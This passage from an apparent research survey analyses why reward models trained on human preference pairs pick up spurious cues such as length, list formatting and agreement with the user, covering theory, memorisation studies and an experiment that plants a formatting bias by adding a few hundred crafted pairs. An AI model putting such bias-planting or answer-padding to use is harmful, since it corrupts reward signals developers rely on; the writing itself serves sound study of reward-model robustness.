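The linearised optimum depends only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from. A larger sample from the same distribution gives better estimates of both, so the length weight converges to its exact value, which is 0.3 in the left-hand collection, and not to zero. Models trained on a thousand pairs from that collection would have length weights scattered around 0.3, and models trained on a million would have weights very close to it.

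Moya and colleagues turn this into a statement about performance in use. With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the training distribution and a shifted one, let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the actual choices in $Q$. Write $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ for the best weights on each distribution, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ pairs. Then

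$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

They prove that the estimation part shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small bias from regularisation. The proof assumes bounded features and weights, small score differences, and a $Q$ that doesn't vary too much more than $P$. The shift part doesn't depend on $n$, so more data from $P$ doesn't reduce it.

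How much harm this does depends on what changes between $P$ and $Q$. If nothing changes, the weight on length does no damage. With the linearised weights from the left-hand collection, the chosen answer leads by 0.35 points on average. That lead falls to 0.27 if length stops correlating with the annotators' choice, and to 0.19 if the correlation reverses. Even when length is unrelated to the choice, it moves individual comparisons up or down at random, so an average effect of zero doesn't make the model robust.

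A nonzero weight on length is also not enough to count as a shortcut, if a shortcut means a rule that fails. With weights of 0.67 on correctness and 0.27 on length, the model ranks the correct answer higher in every pair in this collection, even when that answer is shorter. The shift only makes the model less confident. Length would outweigh correctness only if the length difference were more than two and a half times as large as any in the training pairs. A policy that learns to pad its answers could produce such a difference.

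### When the weight is exactly zero

The argument about more data assumes that the weight at the optimum isn't zero, which the word "generically" in the theorem is meant to ensure. In their appendix, Moya and colleagues define the word as holding outside a set of cases with measure zero, and they name exact cancellation between the two channels as the exception. A random draw of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from a continuous range would have zero probability of producing such a case. In the example, with a core mean of 0.4 and a cross moment of 0.5, only a spurious mean of exactly 0.2 gives a zero weight.

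But annotators don't draw $\mu$ at random. Their choices determine it, and the right-hand collection shows that a very natural way of choosing leads straight to the exception. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model based on core features alone, with weights $w$. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ be the block of $\Sigma$ for the core features and $\Sigma_{sc}$ the block of cross moments. With $\beta = 1$ and the same straight-line approximation as before, the means are

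$$\mu_c \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma_{cc}\,w, \qquad \mu_s \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma_{sc}\,w.$$

The spurious mean comes entirely from the correlation with the core features. Putting these values into $\Sigma\theta^* = 2\mu$ gives $\theta_c^* = w$ and $\theta_s^* = 0$. With $w = 0.8$ and a cross moment of 0.5, the core mean is 0.4 and the spurious mean is 0.2, as in the right-hand collection.

The result holds without the approximation. The Bradley-Terry loss is a negative log-likelihood, so its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A model achieves this if it puts the same weights on the core features as the annotators do and ignores all other features. It is the only linear model that does, as long as no feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others.

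The model does at least as well without length even if annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It is enough that their choices depend only on the core features and that, among pairs with a given core difference, the average length difference is proportional to that core difference. The loss is a convex function of the score difference, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing the length term in the score with its average given the core features can't raise the average loss.

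The exception seems to be the case the theory was meant to describe. Moya and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same when spurious features change and core features don't, and they set the spurious part of the true weights to zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues also assume that preferences depend only on core features, and then restate both channels and the claim about more data. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the original paper, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) claim that the models learn to give weight to every feature that correlates with true value, even without misspecified preference data and even in the limit of infinite data. One of the three told a reader that, under the post's assumptions, this also holds when preferences perfectly match the real quality of the answers, but didn't mention the cancellation.

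The paper comes closest to answering this in its discussion, where Moya and colleagues write that the theory doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model of annotators and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. That is correct, and the theorem applies whatever produced $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. But the remark doesn't support the broader claim that correct labels still produce spurious weights, because many kinds of correct label produce the statistics that cancel.

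### What the result needs

A spurious feature keeps its weight at the optimum only if it helps predict the annotators' choices in a way that the core features the model uses can't. The simplest case is that the annotators like the cue, as in the left-hand collection. In the linear experiments that Moya and colleagues describe first in their appendix, the labels depend on the full feature difference, including its spurious part, even though the theory assumes that the spurious part doesn't affect the labels.

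Another possibility is that the model has little or no information about the core features. If a reward model can't check which planet has the shortest day, and correct answers tend to be longer, then length is evidence of correctness and the best available prediction uses it. The paper's neural-network experiments have this structure. A hidden quality determines the labels, and each of ten core features measures it with noise as large as the variation in quality. A single shortcut feature is the quality multiplied by 6, with a noise level of only 0.15. It is a far better guide to quality than the core features, so any accurate model would use it.

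A model of the wrong form has the same problem. Suppose quality is the product of accuracy and clarity, so that a clear but false answer is worth nothing. A weighted sum of accuracy and clarity can't represent this. If length tracks the product more closely than the sum does, length will get some weight even though the model has every core feature as input and the annotators ignore length.

The appendix also contains an example with labels based on core features alone, in which the spurious weight is nonzero for a different reason. The example has five items, but the training data includes comparisons of only three pairs. In the one comparison where the second core feature differs, the spurious feature differs by the same amount, so the data determines only the sum of their two weights, which should be 0.1. Gradient descent on the strict preferences, starting from zero, moves both weights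 equally and ends with each at 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires that no feature difference be an exact combination of the others. More data of the same kind can't help, but enough repetitions of a comparison in which the two features differ by different amounts would.

Two further experiments in the appendix are harder to interpret. In one, Moya and colleagues used Bradley-Terry labels based only on core features, correlated the spurious features with them, and trained on 10,000 samples for 15,000 steps. The spurious weights overshot, then drifted downwards, but ended larger than the formula predicted. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that had grown too large for the linear approximation. The weights may also have been slowly returning to zero. In the right-hand collection, the linearised equations for gradient descent from zero give the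 same pattern. The length weight rises to about 0.15 while the correctness weight is still about 0.49, and then declines. Stopping training early would therefore leave some reliance on length even though the optimum has none. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because spreading a given score difference over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting all of it on one.

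The other experiment looks like a counterexample. In its listed settings, the labels depend only on the core features, yet accuracy levelled off just below chance when the spurious features changed sign, even with up to 50,000 training samples. A model with no weight on the spurious features would have scored the same before and after the change. Those features probably carried some information about the labels that the core features lacked, for instance because the experimenters generated the spurious features from the labels, but the listed settings don't confirm this.

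In the hotel experiment, the label always favored the hotel with the higher utility under a fixed formula, so the labels contained no errors. If a linear model is given everything that determines such labels, the exact loss has no finite minimum, because larger weights on the core features always reduce it further, and the score differences become too large for the approximation to hold. What the model learns then depends on how easily it can extract each feature and on when training stops. The language model had to work out the utility from prices, distances, star ratings and amenities that mattered only to some guests. The spurious attributes, such as street number and lobby size, each appeared in the text as a single number or word and followed the utility almost perfectly in training.

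## Deciding which features are spurious when the label is a human judgement

So far we have taken the division into core and spurious features as given, which is mostly harmless for images. The designer of an animal classifier can stipulate that grass doesn't affect whether something is a cow. Anyone can check this by cutting the animal out of the photograph and asking people what it is. They will still say it is a cow.

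Neither step works as well for a preference pair. The label records which answer a person liked, so anything that made the person like it is arguably a core feature. Changing only an answer's length is also hard. A 50-word version of the Jupiter answer has no room to explain how astronomers measure the planet's rotation, so an annotator who prefers the longer version may be responding to the explanation rather than the length.

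### Three explanations for the same choices

Suppose that long answers win more often than their correctness can explain. One possible explanation is that annotators care about some other quality that longer answers tend to have, and not about length itself. Another is that they favour length but would change their minds on reflection, for instance once they noticed that the extra sentences added nothing. A third is that they favour length and are right to do so.

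| | Do choices change if only the length changes? | Would annotators stand by this on reflection? | Should length raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length travels with quality | No | Doesn't arise | No |
| Labeller bias | Yes | No | No |
| Legitimate preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The annotators' choices alone can't show which row applies. In the previous section's collection, where the longer answer won 65% of pairs, the correct answer won 73% of the time when it was longer and 60% when it was shorter. A legitimate preference would produce these figures if true quality were 0.71 times correctness plus 0.30 times length and annotators chose accordingly. Labeller bias would also produce them if true quality depended only on correctness and annotators mistakenly added 0.30 times length.

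For the remaining row, suppose that one answer in every pair is more complete, and that the more complete answer is also the longer one in three quarters of pairs, whichever answer is correct. Annotators ignore length. The correct answer wins 80% of the time when it is also the more complete one and 53% when it isn't. It therefore wins $0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.53 = 0.73$ of the time when it is longer and $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.53 = 0.60$ when it is shorter. A reward model with information about correctness and length, but not completeness, would get the same data in all three cases, however many pairs the developers collected.

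Padding the answers without adding content would help show whether annotators care about length itself or only about completeness, because padding will change their choices only if they care about length. To tell whether a preference for length is a bias or legitimate, someone would then have to ask the annotators to reconsider, or compare their choices with a standard they didn't set.

### When the question calls for length

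Annotators may want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast requests to "Explain to me like I'm five" with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which needs only a direct reply. They argue that methods for removing length bias go wrong by treating both kinds of prompt alike. In their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation, the reward model computes a quality score $q$, a length score $\ell$, and a weight $w$ that depends only on the prompt:

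$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Extra terms in the training loss push the correlation between $q$ and the answer's length towards zero and make $\ell$ follow length closely.

Bu and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter reward models on WebGPT. They compared their method with ordinary training, the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried, and ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality without adjusting for the prompt. They then trained a policy using each reward model. The starting model's answers averaged 198 in length.

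| | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between score and length | Average length of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, answers from the adaptive policy beat those from the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%. The policies trained with balanced data and ODIN lost more often than they won.

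The test labels have the same source as the training labels, so the lower accuracy of the two uniform methods doesn't show that annotators were right to care about length. If those annotators were biased towards length, a reward model without that bias would be less accurate on their labels. Bu and colleagues also report failure rates on "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but they divided the data by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by judging what each prompt called for. Balanced data raised the failure rate on the length-sensitive part from 19% to 44%. If that part consists of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, any method that reduces reliance on length would tend to raise the failure rate there.

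Bu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the preference itself varies. In comparisons taken from Reddit, the correlation between human ratings and length differed between forums on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice. They also measured each reward model's reliance on length by lengthening the chosen answers and shortening the rejected ones, then doing the reverse, and comparing the model's accuracy in the two cases. The adaptive model's reliance on length followed the human pattern across forums more closely than ODIN's did. So a single fixed weight on length describes these annotators badly, whether or not their preferences are justified.

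### What annotators favour

Researchers have recently started to extract the features that predict human choices without naming them in advance. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to infer the reasons, such as conciseness, behind 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports the weights of linear preference models built on automatically discovered features. The feature "is structured with clear, distinct sections" had one of the largest positive weights in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, as did "is longer and more detailed" in a Reddit collection.

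Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses its input through a few learned features, then represented each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model put these features into words. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results mostly concern matters of judgement.

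On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. The two answers there come from different models, so this could be because better models also format their answers well. A difference between models can't explain the result for Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model wrote all the candidate answers to a prompt. Writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate there by 48 points. The lists may still have had more useful content, but many annotators probably liked the format itself.

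Whether list formatting is a spurious feature depends on who will read the answer. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, and no other feature they examined divided annotators as much. Annotators can't correct this disagreement by reflecting, because it is a difference of taste. A list may be the better answer for most readers but the worse one for almost a fifth.

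Agreement with the user seems the clearest candidate for labeller bias, at least on factual questions. A user who believes that Saturn has the shortest day may choose an answer that agrees, and would presumably withdraw that choice after looking it up. Opinions often can't be checked this way, and annotators don't consistently reward flattery. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms. Community Alignment annotators disfavoured such answers, and an optimistic framing that left out criticism gained 12 points. In the PRISM dataset, whose annotators often discussed contentious topics, answers lost 8 points for asserting definitive opinions and 14 for declining to express any. None of these features directly measures agreement with the user's beliefs.

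Agreement with the user can also correlate with an answer's length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. An annotator who only liked long answers would therefore often seem to reward disagreement.

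Annotators' sensible choices can still teach a model a shortcut. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Movva and colleagues suggest that annotators may rightly have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but that a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid uncertainty altogether. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, but a reward model could wrongly apply the same penalty where sustainability is relevant.

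### Two formal definitions

In their theory, Moya and colleagues assume that every feature is either causal, meaning it captures an answer's true quality, or spurious, and that changing only the spurious features doesn't change human preferences. The true weights on the spurious features are therefore zero. Veitch and colleagues had required predictors to have this kind of invariance, whereas Moya and colleagues assume that people have it.

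But they also write that annotators may prefer longer or more formal answers of the same quality. They call such features spurious because the correlations should not, "by design", determine how the policy behaves. If "human preferences" means the recorded choices, a preference for longer answers contradicts the invariance assumption, because the annotator's choice changes with length alone. The two statements are compatible if the phrase means what people would prefer on reflection, but then we can't infer the true weights from the recorded choices.

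This ambiguity affects the theory's main result. If annotators' choices are invariant to length, the best weight on length can be exactly zero, as in the right-hand collection of the previous section. If only their considered preferences are invariant, bias in the recorded choices can keep it above zero.

In the hotel experiment, the formula for a hotel's utility determines which attributes are spurious. Those it ignores include the building's age, the year of its last renovation and the tier of the hotel chain, so Moya and colleagues declared them spurious, although real travellers might reasonably care about all three. Human preferences come with no such formula. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that causal and spurious factors are entangled in real preference data, and they call the division between them an idealisation that their analysis needs but their remedy, training on ties, does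 not. Yet anyone who constructs ties by hand must make the same division when deciding that two answers are equally good despite their differences.

Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature statistically. They assume a true reward $R(x,y)$ for every answer, a fixed list of measurable surface features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, and an audit distribution $\mu$, the fixed set of prompts and answers on which the reward model is tested. No feature on the list may duplicate a combination of the others, and the features must also satisfy a realisability condition. Feature $\phi_i$ is then spurious if, once the prompt and the other features are known, it tells us nothing more about the expected true reward:

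$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

Otherwise they call it structurally relevant.

Whether a feature meets this condition depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose that, for some prompt, 75% of the long answers and 25% of the short ones are correct, and that the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If length is the only feature on the list, the expected reward is 0.75 for long answers and 0.25 for short ones, so length is structurally relevant. If the list also includes correctness, length is spurious, because it doesn't affect the expected reward once correctness is known. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition may classify length as relevant when it partly indicates quality. They consider this cautious because their analysis is then more likely to miss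 a case in which a remedy shifts reliance to another cue than to report one falsely.

The definition also assumes that someone knows the true reward, which preference data doesn't supply. Lamparth and colleagues say that such data alone can't fully identify the underlying causal division, and the three versions of the length example illustrate why. They name three kinds of additional evidence or assumption that could support finer distinctions:

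- interventions, such as editing one feature and asking people to choose again, as researchers have done for five common cues
- gold labels, meaning trusted judgements of quality
- distributional invariance, the assumption that genuine preferences remain stable across settings while spurious correlations change

Invariance is difficult to apply to preferences because legitimate preferences also vary between settings. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, and the annotators in each setting may have been right about what suited it.

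### Is "spurious" a value judgement?

Whether a feature counts as spurious can depend on whose standard is applied. On LMArena, answers that refused the user's request lost 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. In the pairs with the strongest refusals, Movva and colleagues found that the refusing answer had correctly turned down a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. The voters had written those requests themselves and might well stand by their votes on reflection. Movva and colleagues nevertheless treated the votes as misaligned, so they were applying a standard other than the voters' own.

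Lamparth and colleagues accept that such decisions are unavoidable. They write that anyone who targets a feature for removal is declaring it spurious, whether or not preference data could establish that it is. Image classification involves a similar decision because, as Geirhos and colleagues conceded, the intended solution depends on who is judging. The decision causes less trouble there because hardly anyone thinks grass is part of what makes an animal a cow.

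People can still state a value judgement openly and test what follows from it. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which guessing would give 25%. After the swap it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other questions. The decision therefore had the intended effect, but the experiment can't show that it was right, because the benchmark's safety questions depend on a similar judgement.

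Such tests need a more precise claim than "length is spurious". For example, a developer could specify that adding uninformative text to an answer to a factual question should not raise its score. Researchers can then ask annotators whether they agree with the rule, and check whether the annotators' choices and the reward model's scores follow it.

### Why noisy labels matter

The Bradley-Terry loss measures how well a model predicts annotators' choices, which are noisy even when everyone agrees on which features are spurious. If the better answer wins 70% of the time, two annotators who choose independently agree on only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of pairs, and the best possible predictor gets about 70% of choices right. Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter reward model to estimate how predictable their datasets were. Its average AUC was 0.766, where guessing would give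 0.5. Models with eight billion parameters did about as well, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the labels.

Random errors alone don't make a spurious feature useful. In the right-hand collection of the previous section, length had no weight at the optimum even though the correct answer lost 30% of the time. Length becomes useful if it predicts which way annotators will depart from the core features.

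In the collection where the correct answer won 73% of the time when it was longer and 60% when it was shorter, a model that uses only correctness has to predict a 70% chance of the correct answer winning in every pair, which gives an average loss of 0.611. A model that also uses length can predict 73% or 60%, which reduces the loss to 0.603. Accuracy stays at 70% because the correct answer is the better guess in both cases. The improvement is small, but with enough data, a model trained to minimise the loss will learn to use length.

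Length helps much more when the core features don't distinguish the answers. Suppose both answers are equally correct and annotators pick the longer one 65% of the time. Using length raises the best predicted probability that the longer answer is preferred from 50% to 65%. This lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.647, an improvement about six times as large as before, and raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. Even a reward model that detected correctness perfectly would therefore lower its loss by learning what else these annotators liked.

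Some apparent noise is stable disagreement between people. If 82% of annotators always chose lists and 18% always chose paragraphs, the best single reward model would score lists $\log(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$ points higher. It would do the same if every annotator chose lists 82% of the time. We can tell these cases apart if we know who made each choice. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations per annotator to learn individual weights for the preference between paragraphs and lists. This improved their predictions of the same people's other choices by up to 1.1% on the ranking measure.

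The prompt can also carry information about the annotators. A reward model trained on a mixture of Reddit and HH-RLHF comparisons could learn to add points for jokes only when the prompt reads like a Reddit post.

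## Why training favours the shortcut

The reward model with the lowest average loss uses length only if length helps to predict choices that the core features don't fully determine. Image classifiers, however, rely on backgrounds such as grass even when they can recognise the cow and the grass adds no information about the label. Vision researchers have therefore looked for a cause in how training selects one of the many rules that fit the data.

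### Simple rules first

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. To test how strong this tendency is, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which several coordinates predicted the label. They counted a coordinate as simpler if a piecewise linear classifier needed fewer pieces to get the best accuracy from that coordinate alone. In one dataset, a single cut along one coordinate separated the two classes, while along the other coordinates the classes alternated in five bands.

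The trained networks used only the simplest coordinate. Randomising it reduced their ranking of examples to chance, while randomising all the others left the ranking perfect. This held for three types of network, and adding more of the complex coordinates didn't change it. By this measure, counting words, which needs only one cut, is a much simpler rule than checking which planet has the shortest day.

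Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the field had no general definition of a feature, so earlier studies used partly artificial data in which features are easy to identify. They supply a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's. So balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers wouldn't remove every effect of the bias.

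### Memorised exceptions

Simplicity bias doesn't explain what a network does with the pictures that break its simple rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in two image collections in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blonde hair, and blonde men were rare. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers trained models of increasing size, giving the rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

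The smallest CelebA network made mistakes on its training pictures and mislabelled 25.6% of the test pictures in its worst group. The largest networks made no training mistakes and had a lower average error, but their error in the worst group exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training pictures did better than 42.4%. The large models had fitted the rare pictures using patterns that didn't carry over to new ones, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising.

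"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) suggests that large models prefer rules that leave fewer examples to memorise. Suppose that the background gives the right label for 900 of 1,000 training pictures, and the visible features of the bird give it for 850. A large model can reach zero training error by following the background and memorising the other 100 pictures, or by following the bird and memorising the other 150. A small model can't memorise that many, so if it follows the background, it mislabels pictures in the rare groups, where the background doesn't match the bird. Training gives those groups extra weight, so these errors add heavily to its loss.

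Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this explanation. Larger models again did worse on the rare groups, but the effect disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. Larger models did worse only if the spurious feature was about as informative as the core feature or more so.

Model size matters in fewer cases than the title of their paper suggests. Without extra weight on rare groups, the worst-group error was high for models of every size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also notes that the finding concerns reweighted training, and analyses ordinary training instead. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the cue and error on data like the training set, so a model can do better on such data by using the cue.

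### When the core feature settles the label

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that even a small linear model can prefer a shortcut to a perfect core feature. The label $y$ in their example is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is

$$x = [\,10z,\; y,\; \delta\,].$$

The second coordinate is the label itself, so it is a perfect core feature. The cue $z$ agrees with $y$ in 90% of the training examples, and $\delta$ consists of 298 random numbers. The training set had 1,000 examples, and in the test set the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, though it got every training example right.

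The reason is the loss, which for one example is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$. It keeps falling as the margin, $y\,w^\top x$, grows, so with a perfect core feature the weights can grow without limit. Gradient descent eventually approaches the direction of the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

When the training set contains a single exception to the cue, the solution that uses the cue and memorises the exception is much smaller than the one that uses only the core feature. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The cue's coordinate is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.15 on the cue gives the 999 ordinary examples a margin of 1.5 and the exception a margin of $-1.5$. Adding weights that match the exception's 298 random numbers can raise its margin by 2.5, to 1. This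 adds only about $2.5^2/298 \approx 0.02$ to the sum of squares and barely changes the margins of the other examples, whose random numbers are unrelated. The total is about 0.04.

Puli and colleagues prove that the cue contributes more than the core feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the cue's scale is large enough, and there are enough random coordinates for the number of exceptions. The resulting model does worse than chance on new exceptions. Their example has 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so shortcut learning doesn't require more parameters than data. This revises the view that oversized models cause the problem, but keeps the idea that a model can memorise exceptions easily.

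A rule that uses only the core feature would give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that increase again once a margin passes a threshold. These losses reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks.

The same mathematics applies to a linear reward model. Replacing $y\,x$ with the feature difference $\Delta\phi$ turns the loss above into the Bradley-Terry loss. However, the proof assumes that the core feature favours the chosen answer in every pair, which was true of the hotel labels but isn't true of noisy human choices. A large reward model can still fit all its training pairs by memorising some of them, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

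### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation in reward models. They used about 58,000 preference pairs from the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people compared answers from 21 language models, and 137,000 English pairs from Community Alignment, in which one model wrote all the answers. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five. Each person's pairs were included or left out together, so a model that hadn't seen a pair couldn't have learned that person's tastes from their other choices.

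A pair's counterfactual memorisation is

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

where each expectation averages the predictions of the models in question. If models that trained on a pair give the person's choice a probability of 0.9 on average, and models that didn't give it 0.4, the pair's memorisation is 0.5. Most pairs had high probabilities either way, and few had high memorisation.

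To find out what distinguished the memorised pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues recorded 84 properties of each answer and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict each pair's two probabilities from these features, then split each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution.

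| | PRISM dataset, in training | PRISM dataset, held out | Community Alignment, in training | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
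| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first row concerns easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer. In the PRISM dataset, the probability for training pairs rose steadily with the gap between the user's two ratings, but the probability for held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models waste memorisation on easy pairs, where widening the score difference safely lowers the loss. This resembles Puli and colleagues' point about margins. However, the training loss for PRISM already included the rating gap, a method that helps when the answers clearly differ and hurts when they are similar, so the loss may have produced some of the effect. The result was similar for Community Alignment, where the loss had no such ratings to use, but the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several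 people had answered.

Which language model wrote an answer was the best predictor of memorisation in the PRISM dataset. The reward models favoured some language models' answers over others, and users ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order, so recognising a model's style helped to identify good answers. Relying on style would still mislead a reward model when a usually weaker model gave the better answer. The reward models did badly on held-out pairs in which a favoured model lost, and much better on the same pairs if they had trained on them.

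In Community Alignment, the reward models did poorly on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, but nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment. The researchers infer that the reward models memorised this trait. That is hard to establish, because the trait is the same for both answers in a pair. If these people chose less predictably, fitting their pairs would take more memorisation even without a shortcut.

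Answer length affected predictions about twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs. Held-out predictions were better when the chosen answer was longer or more complex than when it was shorter or simpler. Training on pairs with shorter or simpler chosen answers made up for much of this difference. A separate analysis of the answers' embeddings found that, in the PRISM dataset, strongly memorised pairs often had a very brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word.

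Compliance worked similarly. Reward models readily predicted that people would choose an answer that did what they asked, but had to memorise cases where people chose a refusal. Sycophancy mattered little overall. When only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, the models predicted held-out choices less accurately, so they had not learned a general rule to reward such answers.

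Verhoeven and colleagues trained the models for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although one pass gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs (65% against 63% for the PRISM dataset, and 72% against 69% for Community Alignment). Reward models trained in the usual way therefore probably memorise less. Each held-out estimate also comes from only five models.

### How close the match is

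For length, the reward models show the same pattern that Sagawa and colleagues found. They predict aligned pairs well whether or not they saw them in training, but they predict conflicting pairs much better if they did. Similarly, the large CelebA networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but failed on new ones.

The cause may not be the same in both studies. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the spurious feature from their simulations, the failure disappeared, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues report only associations. Human choices are also noisier than labels for hair colour. If someone carelessly clicks on a short, wrong answer, no model can predict that choice without having seen it, so the pair has high counterfactual memorisation even for a model that ignores length.

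The length cue is also weaker than the spurious feature in the simulations, which matched the label in 90% of examples. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the time. A rule that is right 60% of the time leaves 40% of pairs to memorise, so it reduces memorising only if the available core features are right even less often. Verhoeven and colleagues also haven't reproduced the effect of model size. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the PRISM dataset memorised slightly more than the smaller one and gave similar results otherwise, but they tested a much narrower range of sizes than Sagawa and colleagues did.

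### Changing the strength of the cue

Experiments that plant a cue in the data avoid some of these uncertainties. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all pairs containing bold type or lists from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer used bold type or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 pairs that differed only in format.

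Without added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% of biased pairs raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, the same additions raised the rate from 57.5% to 61% and 88%, respectively. The filtered collection had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. But the cue was stronger than the small percentage suggests, because the formatted answer won every pair in which the two answers differed in format. The two answers had the same content, so no core feature could explain the choice.

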